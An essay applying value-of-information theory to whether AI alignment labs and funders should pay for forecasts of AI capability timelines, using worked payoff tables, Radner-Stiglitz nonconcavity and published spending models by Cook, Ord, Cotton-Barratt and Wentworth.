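# When Forecasts of AI Progress Are Worth Buying for Alignment Research Decisions

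## The decision and how to price a forecast

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and remain correctable. A lab that does this work has to choose a research agenda, which sets what problems to work on, with what people and compute, and for how long. It usually has to choose before it knows how much time it has. That depends on when AI will reach a capability milestone, a stated level of ability such as fully automating AI research, and nobody knows that date. Forecasters can offer a timeline, which in this field means a probability distribution over the date of the milestone. To get a sharper timeline, the lab must spend money on surveys, models and forecasters' hours, or delay its commitments until the forecast is ready.

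There are four main answers to whether the lab should buy the forecast. One is to buy it before choosing an agenda, because an agenda suited to the wrong date can waste years of work. Another is to ignore forecasts, on the view that the best agenda is much the same at every plausible date. The lab could also invest in stages, making small commitments now and keeping real options, which are rights without the obligation to start, expand, delay or abandon a project once more is known. Or it could plan for all dates at once and divide its effort between early and late ones. All four answers depend on how much a forecast would change what the lab does, which decision analysts have had a way to measure since the 1960s.

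### Two agendas and one unknown date

Suppose the lab is considering two research agendas and has staff for only one. The fast agenda is empirical. Researchers test current models for deceptive or disobedient behaviour, try to train it away, and build monitors to catch what is left. Its lead time, the time between committing to a line of research and having usable results, is about a year. The slow agenda is foundational. Researchers try to work out what it means for a learning system to have a goal, and how to prove that a particular system has the intended one. That might take a decade and produce few usable results before the end.

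To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the milestone will arrive either "soon" (in about two years) or "late" (in about fifteen), and that the lab thinks each is equally likely. The payoffs below are illustrative, in arbitrary units of useful safety work.

| | Milestone soon | Milestone late |
|---|---|---|
| Fast agenda | 60 | 40 |
| Slow agenda | 10 | 80 |

The fast agenda loses some of its value if the milestone comes late, because tools built for today's models become outdated. The slow agenda is nearly worthless if the milestone comes soon, because the lab won't have finished it.

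Without a forecast, the lab picks the fast agenda, because its expected payoff is 50 (half of 60 plus half of 40) and the slow agenda's is 45.

That choice depends on p, the probability of "soon". The fast agenda is worth 40 + 20p and the slow one 80 − 70p, so the two are equal at p = 4/9, or 44.4%. Above this switching point the lab should go fast, and below it slow. The lab's current belief of one half is fairly close to the switching point, on the fast side, so the value of a forecast depends almost entirely on how far a report could push that belief below 44.4%.

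### What knowing the date would be worth

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before choosing. Two works of the 1960s gave the idea its usual form. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer wanted to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable for the economics of sampling. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard used the example of a construction firm about to bid for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, and asked what the firm should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest rival bid.

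Howard's method is to work out how well the firm would do if it could choose its bid after hearing the answer, average that over all the answers the clairvoyant might give, and subtract what the firm expects to earn by bidding blind. Let a stand for the action, s for the unknown state of the world, u(a, s) for the payoff and E for an expected value. Then:

value of perfect information = E[max over a of u(a, s)] − max over a of E[u(a, s)]

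The two terms contain the same operations in a different order. In the first, the decision-maker learns the state and then picks the best action for it. In the second, the decision-maker must choose the same action for every state.

Half the time, a clairvoyant would report "soon", and the lab would go fast and get 60. The other half of the time, the lab would go slow and get 80. The average is 70, compared with 50 without the clairvoyant, so perfect information is worth 20. If the lab would pay a million dollars for one unit of payoff, it should pay up to 20 million dollars to know the date for certain, and no forecast can be worth more than that.

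The value of perfect information depends on what the lab believed beforehand. Above the switching point, it helps only if it reveals that the milestone is late, in which case the lab gets 80 instead of 40. It is therefore worth 40 × (1 − p), so a lab that already puts 90% on "soon" should pay at most 4. Below the switching point, it is worth 50p. The value peaks at about 22 at the switching point, where p is 44.4%. A lab that is very unsure of the date but far from 44.4% has less use for a forecast than a lab at 44.4%.

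### What an imperfect forecast would be worth

Real forecasters make mistakes. The value of a noisy forecast is the expected gain from an imperfect one before deducting its cost, and textbooks call it the expected value of sample information. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (2021), written for people who model public health, defines it as the expected benefit of collecting a specific dataset, for example one of a given sample size. If y is the report that the forecaster delivers:

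value of a noisy forecast = E over y of [max over a of E[u(a, s) given y]] − max over a of E[u(a, s)]

The change from the earlier formula is that the lab now chooses on a revised belief instead of on the truth.

Suppose a forecaster is right 80% of the time, whether the milestone is soon or late. The lab started at one half, so a "soon" report raises its probability of "soon" to 80%. The fast agenda is then worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 and the slow one 24, so the lab chooses the fast agenda. A "late" report lowers the probability to 20%. The fast agenda is then worth 44 and the slow one 66, so the lab chooses the slow one. The two reports are equally likely, so the lab expects the average of 56 and 66, which is 61, or 11 more than it would expect without the forecast.

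All of that 11 comes from the "late" report. When the forecaster reports "soon", the lab does what it would have done anyway and gains only reassurance. When the forecaster reports "late", which happens half the time, the lab switches from an agenda worth 44 to one worth 66, a gain of 22.

If the forecaster's accuracy drops to 55%, the lab still puts 45% on "soon" after a "late" report. That is above 44.4%, so the lab goes fast whichever report it gets. The forecast improves the lab's beliefs about the date, but it is worth nothing to this decision because the lab would go fast anyway. For a forecaster who is right with probability q, the value is 45q − 25 when q is above 5/9 (about 55.6%) and zero below that.

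| Forecaster is right | Value of the forecast | Loss from waiting that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 2 | 3.8% |
| 70% | 6.5 | 11.5% |
| 80% | 11 | 18.0% |
| 90% | 15.5 | 23.7% |
| 100% | 20 | 28.6% |

Lecture notes from *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, give two bounds that apply well beyond this example. The value of information is never negative, because at worst the decision-maker makes the same choice as before, and it never exceeds the value of perfect information. But the lower bound assumes that the information arrives without delay.

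### The cost of waiting

A lab that waits for a forecast starts later on whichever agenda it picks. Suppose the wait shrinks every payoff in the first table by the same fraction d. The lab then expects 61 × (1 − d) with the 80% forecast, compared with 50 if it starts at once. The two are equal when d is 11/61, or about 18%. If waiting shrinks the payoffs by more than that, the lab should choose without the forecast, even if the forecast is free. Even a perfect forecast is not worth waiting for if the wait shrinks the payoffs by more than 28.6%.

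A uniform loss is probably the wrong model for a lab, though, because a six-month delay matters a great deal if the milestone is two years off and very little if it is fifteen. Of the 61 units that the lab expects with the 80% forecast, 25 come from the cases where the milestone is soon and 36 from the cases where it is late. If waiting reduces only the 25, in proportion to the time lost, a six-month wait removes a quarter of them and leaves the lab with 54.75, still better than 50. A twelve-month wait removes half and leaves 48.5, so the lab would have done better to start.

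Chemical regulators face a similar problem and have worked it out in more detail than anyone has for AI. They must decide whether to restrict a substance while people are already exposed to it, and can choose between quick, rough toxicity tests and slow, precise ones. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) defines the cost of delay as the value a test result would have if it arrived immediately, minus its value when it actually arrives. The net benefit is the value of the result when it arrives, minus the price of the test.

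Hagiwara and colleagues compared a hypothetical one-year test costing $5,000 with a five-year test costing $5 million that measures toxicity about a hundred times more precisely. In their scenario with the least prior knowledge, and a regulator who restricts a chemical only when confident that its risk exceeds a target, the slow test would be worth $36.7 billion and the quick test $31.4 billion if both gave results immediately. With the delay included, the quick test is worth more, at $28.9 billion against $23.1 billion. But when they assumed that some preliminary toxicity data already existed, the slow test was worth more with the same regulator, even after the delay. Elsewhere in the paper, a test that removes 40% of the uncertainty almost immediately is worth slightly more than one that removes 70% after five years.

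The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then applied the framework to its own rapid assessment, which is based on a five-day animal study of gene activity. The alternative was the traditional assessment, which uses a two-year rodent study and takes about eight years. Hagiwara (2023), in *Case Study Results*, estimated the value of each to a regulator who weighs health benefits against the cost of controls, assuming medium levels of exposure. If both were available immediately, the traditional assessment would be worth $143 billion and the rapid one $133 billion. A six-month delay reduces the value of the rapid assessment to $121 billion, while an eight-year delay reduces that of the traditional one to minus $26 billion.

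So the more accurate study is worse than no study, because the regulator loses eight years even if it ignores the result. The usual argument that a study's value can't fall below zero relies on the regulator's freedom to ignore the result, but that freedom doesn't recover the lost time.

The value lost by waiting depends on what the decision-maker would otherwise have done. Hagiwara also calculated the value of each assessment for a regulator who restricts nothing until the evidence is conclusive. For that regulator, the traditional assessment was still worth $135 billion after the delay, compared with $284 billion for the rapid one, because the regulator would not have acted in the meantime anyway. When exposure was high and varied widely, both assessments had negative value for the regulator who weighs costs and benefits, because the risk already looked bad enough to act on. An alignment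 lab with a workable agenda and staff ready to start is more like the regulator who could have acted.

For the regulator who weighs costs and benefits, the rapid assessment did better in eight of the nine baseline scenarios once delay was taken into account. EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* reports the same preference across most of the wider set of scenarios, and the final report, by Devito, Harrill and colleagues (2024), *EPA Value of Information Report*, also favours the more timely product. The agency was evaluating its own invention, and the dollar figures rest on many assumed inputs, so the size of the advantage deserves some suspicion. The method does not depend on those figures. It subtracts the harm done by delay from the benefit of better information, and the result can also favour waiting. In an illustration from *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*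 (2025), a paper on drug regulation, two more years of research on a new treatment save patients 435.5 years of good health through better decisions and lose them 127.4 through delay, for a net gain of 308.1.

A lab can also work while it waits for a forecast. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (2026) counts what patients gain from existing treatments during a medical trial as part of the value of continuing it. Similarly, the lab could start the fast agenda on the first day. It then loses nothing if the forecast is "soon", and if the forecast is "late", it only starts the slow agenda late. If the lab loses nothing by switching agendas, the 80% forecast stays worthwhile until the late start has reduced the slow agenda's payoff by a third, compared with only 18% for a lab that waits idle.

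### Why a little information can be worth nothing

The 55% forecaster is an example of a more general result. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. Larger amounts usually are worth something, so the marginal value of information must rise over some range, which economists call a nonconcavity. With most goods, the first unit is worth the most.

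*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains why a small change in belief may not change a decision. When a decision-maker has a finite number of sensible actions, each action is best over a whole region of beliefs. If the decision-maker's belief starts inside a region, information that barely moves it leaves it in that region, so the best action stays the same. For the lab, the fast agenda's region runs from 44.4% to 100%.

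The problem remains even if the lab can split its staff between the agendas in any proportion, so that a small change of belief would move somebody. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the original theorem and its conditions. There must be finitely many states and possible reports, and the probability of each report must change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. There must also be a best choice that approaches the same action, whatever the report, as the information shrinks to nothing.

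With no information, the lab takes the same action whichever report it gets. Slightly more information makes some reports likelier and others less likely in each state, but the probabilities still add up to one, so these changes cancel if the lab's action stays the same. The lab can also adjust its action slightly to fit each report, but it was already at its best split, and if its payoff varies smoothly, a small move from there gains almost nothing. If, for instance, the lab's losses grow with the square of its distance from the ideal split, a forecaster who is right 60% of the time is worth only a ninth as much as one who is right 80% of the time.

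Chade and Schlee list several practical consequences of this for buyers, which Radner and Stiglitz had noted: people will not buy small quantities of information, their demand will jump as the price falls, and they will tend to specialise in producing it. To see the jump in the example, suppose accuracy costs 0.3 units for every percentage point above a coin toss. A 60% forecast then costs 3 units and is worth 2, so a lab that buys it to save money loses 1 unit. An 80% forecast costs 9 units and is worth 11, for a gain of 2.

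The conditions can fail, for example when the lab is indifferent between its options. If its probability of "soon" were exactly 44.4%, any forecast better than a coin toss would determine its choice, and the 55% forecaster, worthless before, would be worth 2.2.

Another failure concerns the form that a small amount of information takes. Chade and Schlee give an example with two states and a signal that rarely appears but settles which state is true when it does. For the lab, this would be a forecaster who nearly always has nothing to report but, if the milestone is late, has a small chance of finding conclusive proof. The forecast is worth 0.2 units if that chance is 1% and 0.4 units if it is 2%, with no dead zone at the start. The value of a little information therefore depends on whether it comes as rare, decisive news or as frequent, vague news.

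Economists disagree about how widely the theorem applies. Whitmeyer measures the amount of information by how far beliefs can be expected to move. If the buyer gets the most useful information of any given amount, the value is concave and the first small amount is worth something. With the least useful information of each amount, the value of the first small amount is almost always zero. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition on the information alone under which the first small amount is worthless to every decision-maker, whatever their payoffs. When that condition fails, the first small amount is worth something for at least one set of payoffs. Chade and Schlee grant that their conditions are strong, but conclude that the nonconcavity is hard to rule out in any fairly general model.

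The lab's decision probably depends on whether it can choose what the forecaster studies. If it can ask for the one finding that would make it change agendas, a small forecasting budget may be well spent. If it can only get a general-purpose forecast that shifts everyone's timeline by a few points, the theorem is a good guide, and the lab should buy either a lot of forecasting or none.

### When to pay

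A lab should pay for a forecast when the forecast can change the lab's choice, is accurate enough, arrives in time, and will lead the lab to act.

Before buying a forecast, the lab can check whether it could change its choice by writing down what it would do on each possible report. If it would do the same thing in every case, it should not buy the forecast. With the payoffs above, the 80% forecaster can change a lab's choice only if the lab's probability of "soon" is between about 17% and 76%. A lab at 80% that heard "late" would fall to 50% and still carry on with the fast agenda, so this forecaster is worth nothing to it, although perfect information would be worth 8.

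A forecast's value depends on which mistakes the forecaster makes, as well as how many. For the lab above that starts at one half, let h be the chance that the forecaster reports "late" when the milestone is late, and f the chance of a "late" report when it is soon. The forecast is worth 20h − 25f, provided that is positive. A false "late" report loses more than a correct one gains because it sends the lab into an agenda worth 10 when it could have had 60. Two forecasters who are both right 80% of the time can therefore differ in value. One who catches only 60% of the late cases but never wrongly reports "late" is worth 12, while one who catches every late case but also reports "late" in 40% of the soon ones is worth 10. We would need track records to tell whether anyone forecasts AI milestones this well.

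Timeliness depends on a lab's existing commitments as well as on the wait for the forecast. Labs sign multi-year contracts, hire people for particular skills and build software around one line of work. Much of this is irreversible cost, meaning money, time or staff effort that the lab cannot recover if it drops the project. A forecast that arrives after those commitments is worth something only if the gain from switching exceeds the cost. In the example, the slow agenda is better by 22 units after a "late" report. If the cost of switching is 10 units, the forecast is worth 6 instead of 11, and if the cost is 22 or more, the forecast is worth nothing.

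The last condition may be the hardest to meet, though it is the easiest to assume. Health economists have studied it because doctors often keep using a treatment after the evidence has turned against it. *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations* (2024), a review of that literature, traces the standard approach to Fenwick and colleagues, who compared the gain from better information with the gain from getting people to act on the information they already have. The same comparison applies to the lab. Suppose there is only an even chance that, after a "late" report, its leaders would close the fast agenda, which has staff and a steady supply of publishable results. The value of the 80% forecast then falls from 11 to 5.5. Hiring a forecaster who is right 90% of the time would raise it to 7.75, while binding the leaders in advance to follow the original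 forecaster would raise it to 11.

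## The case for buying forecasts before choosing an agenda

The lab with a fast and a slow agenda would pay for a forecast because the payoffs invented for it depend sharply on when powerful AI arrives. The case for real labs buying forecasts requires showing that real safety work has similar payoffs. Since 2014, several researchers have tried to work out how the best use of people and money depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. One of them, Tristan Cook, calculated the value of a better timeline forecast in 2022.

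### Early field-building and late direct work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work on a distant danger does the most good. His main reason for waiting is "nearsightedness", his term for how poorly people see distant threats. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

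Some work nevertheless does more good early. Changing course sooner saves more wasted effort, earlier training is useful for more years, and recruits bring in further recruits. Ord thought one early hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of work later. Research that requires a long sequence of steps also needs an early start, though Ord was least certain about this factor.

Ord concluded that people should first build the field and work out its strategy, then gather money, skills and influence they could use for any purpose, and leave most specialist research until the danger was closer. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could be ten times as valuable. These figures are guesses, and the essay contains no formal model.

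The advice depends heavily on how much time is left. Ord assumed 25 to 35 years, because the median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040 in a survey of 174 experts and 2050 among the leading researchers surveyed. A group that expected AI in five years would have to skip to the specialist research. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord gave a median of 2038 for AI capable of taking over the world. The two milestones differ, but the central date has hardly moved since 2014, while the time left has fallen from about 26 years to 12. The passage of time therefore justifies much of the move from field-building to direct work, without a new forecast.

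*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to do direct work early even if AI is probably far off. If AI comes soon, only the people already working on safety will have had time to prepare, whereas many others will have joined them if it comes later. Extra work usually achieves less when a lot has already gone into a problem, so an hour aimed at the early case may achieve more.

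Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined "soon" as within 20 years and "later" as 20 to 70 years away. When nobody knows even roughly how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the work done, so the value of one more unit is proportional to one divided by the total. That gives a model of the direct value of work:

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (P soon ÷ P later) × (N soon ÷ N later) × (R later ÷ R soon)

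P is the probability of each case, N is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and R is all the work the problem will have received by the time AI arrives.

In a separate growth model, work attracts more work, so a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost when AI arrives. The effort needed for a 1% boost depends on H, the amount of work people have done so far, so the ratio becomes (P soon ÷ P later) × (H later ÷ H soon). Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the institute for estimates.

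| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total eventual work, later to soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

With the median estimates, soon work is about 3.3 times as valuable as later work under the direct-value model, while later work is about 1.5 times as valuable as soon work under the growth model. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two and drew only the weak conclusion that the field should pay more attention to early AI.

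Forecasts also matter more in the growth model than in the direct-value model. If the other ratios stay at their medians, soon work has the higher direct value whenever the probability of "soon" is above about 6% (leaving aside the possibility that AI takes more than 70 years). The lowest of the eight estimates implies about 15%, so a researcher who cared only about direct results would not have changed their choice by adopting a colleague's timeline. In the growth model, the switching point is 25%, which falls within the 15% to 63% range of the estimates, so a forecast could have changed the plans of someone building the field.

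Cotton-Barratt suggested that better estimates of all these ratios would be valuable, since swapping one person's estimates for another's might reverse the conclusion. But the estimates of total eventual work varied even more than the probability estimates.

### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, replaced the two periods with a full timeline for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities. In their model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and each year divides it among safety research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Savings grow, while past research and influence gradually lose relevance. Returns diminish quickly. In Cook's best guess, doubling the research budget makes the stock of research grow only 1.23 times as fast.

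Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the timeline, Q(t) is the chance of success if AGI arrives at time t, and d is a discount rate of 2% a year to account for other disasters that could make the work useless. U is therefore roughly the overall probability that AGI goes well.

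If success is moderately difficult, the funder should spend an average of about 30% of its capital each year up to 2030 if the median date for AGI is 2030, about 12% if it is 2040, and 10% if it is 2050. Moving the median from 2030 to 2040 therefore changes the recommended spending far more than moving it from 2040 to 2050. Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3%.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simpler model with the same tendency but much lower rates. When the median date is a decade away, the best plan is to spend 5% a year for that decade. When it is a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that.

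Cook and Corlouer also built a model closer to a lab's position, in which the decision-maker has a stock of capacity instead of money. Capacity includes skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge. The decision-maker can let it grow or "crunch", which means using it up on direct work that soon goes out of date. If the median date is 2030, the best plan is to crunch 5% to 10% of capacity a year. If it is 2040 or 2050, the best plan is to crunch no more than about 3% a year at first and build capacity for later, much as Ord had advised.

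### What a better timeline would be worth

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used both models to estimate the value of changing one's mind about timelines. He compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, and a medium one from the forecasting site Metaculus, with a median of 2039. For each, he found the best plan and calculated how well it would do if the other timeline were correct. The table shows U when success is moderately difficult.

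| Model and plan | Short timeline correct | Medium timeline correct |
|---|---|---|
| Funder, plan for short | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Funder, plan for medium | 0.178 | 0.172 |
| Crunch, plan for short | 0.134 | 0.148 |
| Crunch, plan for medium | 0.113 | 0.217 |

If a funder who is certain of the medium timeline becomes certain of the short one, U rises from 0.178 to 0.213, a gain of 20%. The opposite correction, from short to medium, raises U from 0.127 to 0.172, a gain of 35%. In the crunch model, Cook estimates these gains at 18% and 45%.

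Cook's summary reverses these gains, giving 40% for moving to the short timeline and 20% for moving to the medium one. The summary is probably mistaken, because false confidence in a short timeline does more harm in the worked figures for both models, and Cook says the same when discussing the results. Money spent too early has no chance to grow, and capacity grows faster than money in these models, so using up capacity too early loses even more growth.

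These percentages are much larger than the value of a forecast, because they apply to a funder who starts out certain and wrong. Suppose instead that the funder thinks the two timelines are equally likely. The plan for the medium timeline then has an expected U of 0.175, slightly better than the other plan. Perfect information would raise expected U to 0.1925, a gain of 10%. This gain is an upper limit, because a compromise between the two plans might beat 0.175 without any forecast. For moderate difficulty, the upper limit stays below 12% in both models, whatever the funder initially believes.

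Cook writes that work on timelines is most useful to people who are already highly convinced of short ones. That is right if they are overconfident. But a funder who is justifiably 95% sure of a short timeline should expect to gain only about 1% from learning the truth. Whether a funder who is 95% sure should buy a forecast therefore depends on whether that confidence would hold up under further study, which the funder may be badly placed to judge.

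An imperfect forecast can still be worth a lot to someone with a large budget. In Cook's example, a person puts 60% on the short timeline and expects that further study has a 25% chance of leaving that probability unchanged, a 25% chance of lowering it to 20%, and a 50% chance of raising it to 80%. Cook does not estimate the value of this study, but the table allows a rough estimate for a funder choosing between the two plans. The funder would change plans only if the probability fell to 20%, and would gain 0.029 by doing so. Since this has a 25% chance of happening, the study is worth about 0.007, or 4% of what the funder expected beforehand.

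Cook and Corlouer put the starting capital at $4 billion and found that 10% more of it raised U by 4.7%. By that measure, a 4% gain in U would be worth around $350 million in extra starting capital. The two sets of results use different settings, so this is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, but a serious forecasting project would cost a small fraction of that amount. For anyone responsible for the whole field's money, this is a strong argument for buying forecasts.

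A forecast has to change beliefs a lot to be worth buying, though. Cook found little or no gain from changes of less than ten percentage points, and very little even from moving between 40% and 60%, as Chade and Schlee's account of small amounts of information would predict. When Cook mixed the timelines, putting 75% on the short one gave a median of 2028, 50% gave 2030 and 25% gave 2033. So a forecast that moved the median by a year or two around 2030 would have been worth almost nothing.

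Cook also asked how long it is worth spending on thinking about timelines, using a model that he calls highly flawed. It weighs the time lost to thinking against higher output in the time left. A 20% gain in output from learning that AGI is five years away would justify spending up to a sixth of that time, or ten months, finding out. A 35% gain from learning that it is 17 years away would justify spending about a quarter of that time, or more than four years.

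Cook's two timelines are now out of date, since the short one put a 25% probability on AGI by 2025. But a lab can still use the procedure with its own numbers. It would write down two timelines it takes seriously, find the best plan for each, and estimate how badly each plan would do under the other timeline. If neither plan does badly, the lab does not need the forecast.

### Larger choices for funders and policy planners

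Cook's funder mostly chooses how fast to spend. In 2022 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that the date also affects which projects are worth funding. He was commenting on a post by Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI and thought people overrated research on timelines.

Shulman pointed out that some projects could absorb nearly all the money available to effective altruists, the philanthropic movement that has paid for much of AI safety. His examples were AI labs, chip production and US political spending. If a project helps only when AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that doubles the expected benefit and justifies paying twice as much for the same result. Suppose such a project costs $1 billion and would do $5 billion worth of good if AGI came within the decade. A funder should pay for it only if the probability of that is above 20%.

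A large funder looks at many such projects, each with its own switching point, so a substantial change in the forecast will probably affect at least one of them. A lab choosing between two agendas has only one switching point, and its current forecast may be far from it. Shulman added that early AGI lowers the value of slow alternatives. A technology that needs 30 years to take effect loses more than half its value if the median date for AGI is 20 years away.

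Brundage accepted that backing a lab or buying computing power was a prominent exception to his argument, but he doubted that it depended on dates as much as it seemed to, because a favoured lab could still shape norms and policy if AGI came later. The same dispute arose in the comments on *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022), which argues that dates more than about 18 months away rarely matter to alignment research. When Steven Byrnes cited Shulman's comments as the case that timelines matter to policy planners, johnswentworth replied that buying up chips makes sense only if AGI is less than about five years away, because chipmakers could raise production in about two years and new companies could enter the market in about five. This limits Shulman's example to short timelines, but a funder who sees AGI within five years as a real possibility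 would still want to know how likely it is.

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives a more recent list of choices that depend on when AI research is fully automated, comparing the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Outreach to school and college students is worth much less if the date is 2027, because they would not have time to start careers. Supporting politicians in junior offices helps only if they have time to reach higher office. An AI safety community in China would take years to build, and would matter more at later dates, when Chinese developers are more likely to be ahead. Detailed plans that use only existing safety techniques are most valuable if the date is 2027.

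Forethought grants that many strategies are useful at a range of dates, but notes that work for later dates can't always be postponed without harm. A funder who prepares for 2027 and turns out to be wrong may therefore have lost years of progress on slower projects.

### From a whole field to one lab

The size of Cook's gains depends on guesses. The spending model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook reports thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The starting capital was a share of about $32 billion held by effective altruists. Sam Bankman-Fried held $17 billion of that, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed less than three weeks after the post appeared. In the model, halving the starting capital reduces U from 0.317 to 0.219, and a funder with a tenth of the original capital should save much more.

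Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random. The best fixed spending rate was then 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are much closer together than the 30% and 12% that suited particular timelines, and Cook expected accurate timelines to be worth less in this version. He also thought the field was spending so little that it should spend more under either timeline. A forecast might not change the next decision of a funder in that position.

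The general direction is more reliable than the numbers. With less time left, it makes sense for both funders and labs deciding whether to train new researchers to use existing people and money rather than build up more. Jacob Cannell argued in a comment on johnswentworth's post that if AGI is less than ten years away, it is probably unwise to begin a research career that will produce nothing for five years.

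Other results apply less well to a single lab. Cook's funder pays for the whole field, so it faces diminishing returns and adjusts its spending gradually as its beliefs change. A single lab does only a small part of the field's work, so it can often put everyone on one agenda without exhausting the useful problems. Its choice therefore changes all at once at a switching point. The choice also depends on what other labs do. In Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model, if many groups start preparing for early AI, the value of joining them falls even if the timeline hasn't changed.

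The worse mistake may also differ between funders and labs. A funder that wrongly expects a long wait still has its savings when AGI approaches, but a lab that makes the same mistake may be two years into a ten-year programme, with few results and staff trained for something else. With the payoffs of the fast and slow agendas, a lab that prepares for the wrong date loses 50 units if the milestone comes soon and 40 if it comes late, the opposite of Cook's pattern. A lab should therefore work out its own losses before deciding which kind of forecasting error it most needs to avoid.

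The date AGI arrives may matter most to a lab as a clue to what kind of AI it will face. Replying to johnswentworth, Daniel Paleka argued that whether AGI arrives within ten years or in 10 to 30 is closely related to whether the first dangerous models will resemble current ones. Methods for studying the inner workings of transformers, the design behind today's language models, might fail completely on a different design. The payoff from that research agenda therefore depends on when AGI arrives, and none of the spending models includes an agenda-specific payoff of this kind. johnswentworth agreed that the design matters but thought forecasters should study that question directly.

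Cost is also a larger obstacle for a lab than for a funder. The forecast worth about $350 million to Cook's funder would be worth less than $2 million to a lab with $20 million, if the lab gained in the same proportion. But a forecast costs the same to produce however many labs read it, so a funder who supports many labs could buy one and share it with all of them.

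## The case that arrival dates rarely change the agenda

In August 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, argued that a forecast of when AGI will arrive should rarely change what alignment researchers work on. He limited his claim to the arrival date and set aside how fast AI would improve afterwards.

### Eighteen months and five years

Wentworth estimates that, at any given moment, a competent team would need about 18 months to build the best current idea for aligning an AI, run basic tests and deploy it. He bases this on how long complicated software projects usually take, and calls it an upper bound because the true figure is probably under six months. A project that runs longer has usually hit an unsolved research problem or has bad managers.

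If AGI is more than 18 months away, a lab can therefore put off building and spend its time looking for a better idea. Wentworth doesn't insist that this work be theoretical, because experiments may be the best way to improve understanding.

Recruitment has a longer horizon because a brilliant young person may need three to five years of study before making important progress. An experienced researcher can contribute now but is probably close to their ceiling. If AGI is more than about five years away, Wentworth would invest heavily in recruiting and mentoring. He thinks whether AGI is 10, 30 or 100 years away may matter a great deal to humanity's chances of survival but changes few decisions.

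This is a claim about switching points. Let p be the probability that AGI arrives within the horizon, which is 18 months for research and five years for training. Let G be what a lab gains by preparing for an early arrival if AGI does come within the horizon, and C what it loses by doing so if AGI comes later. The lab should prepare for an early arrival when

p > C ÷ (G + C)

Moving probability from year 30 to year 10 leaves p where it was, so it cannot change the decision.

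In practice, a forecast that moves the median arrival date earlier usually also raises the probability that AGI arrives in the next few years. Suppose for simplicity that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does.

| Median arrival | Chance within 18 months | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 3% | 11% |
| 10 years | 10% | 29% |
| 3 years | 29% | 69% |

Moving the median forecast from 30 years to 10 adds less than seven points to the chance of arrival within 18 months, and Cook found that shifts under ten points were worth little or nothing. But the same move adds 18 points to the chance of arrival within five years, so a lab that would stop taking on long apprenticeships when that chance reached 20% should change its hiring. Wentworth's argument is therefore more reliable for research than for hiring. When a commenter asked what he would think if implementing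 an idea took five years, Wentworth replied that he would probably care a little about the difference between 10 and 100 years, but still mostly not about the difference between 30 and 100.

The 18 months may also be too short, because they don't seem to include time to persuade others to use the result. *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, a reply from 2022, proposes a secure environment for testing dangerous models and warns that convincing AI developers to use it consistently might take some time. If that took two years, the horizon for this kind of research would be three and a half years.

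The reply mostly accepts Wentworth's premises but rejects his conclusion, because AGI might be only five years away. It puts the chance that an AI starts improving itself explosively at about 5% in the next five years and perhaps 10% in the five after that. A 5% chance could justify building the test environment, though it wouldn't justify reorganising most labs. Labs will need a test environment eventually, so they lose little by building it too soon, which means that C is close to zero and so is the switching point.

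### Agendas that need time to finish

A commenter called sudo objected that some research is worth starting only if there is time to finish it. Work on defining what makes a system an agent with goals might be enormously valuable, but probably not quickly. Better ways of confining an AI could be ready soon but might gain only a few weeks. On this view, a lab that expects AGI in ten years and one that expects it in thirty may need to start different projects.

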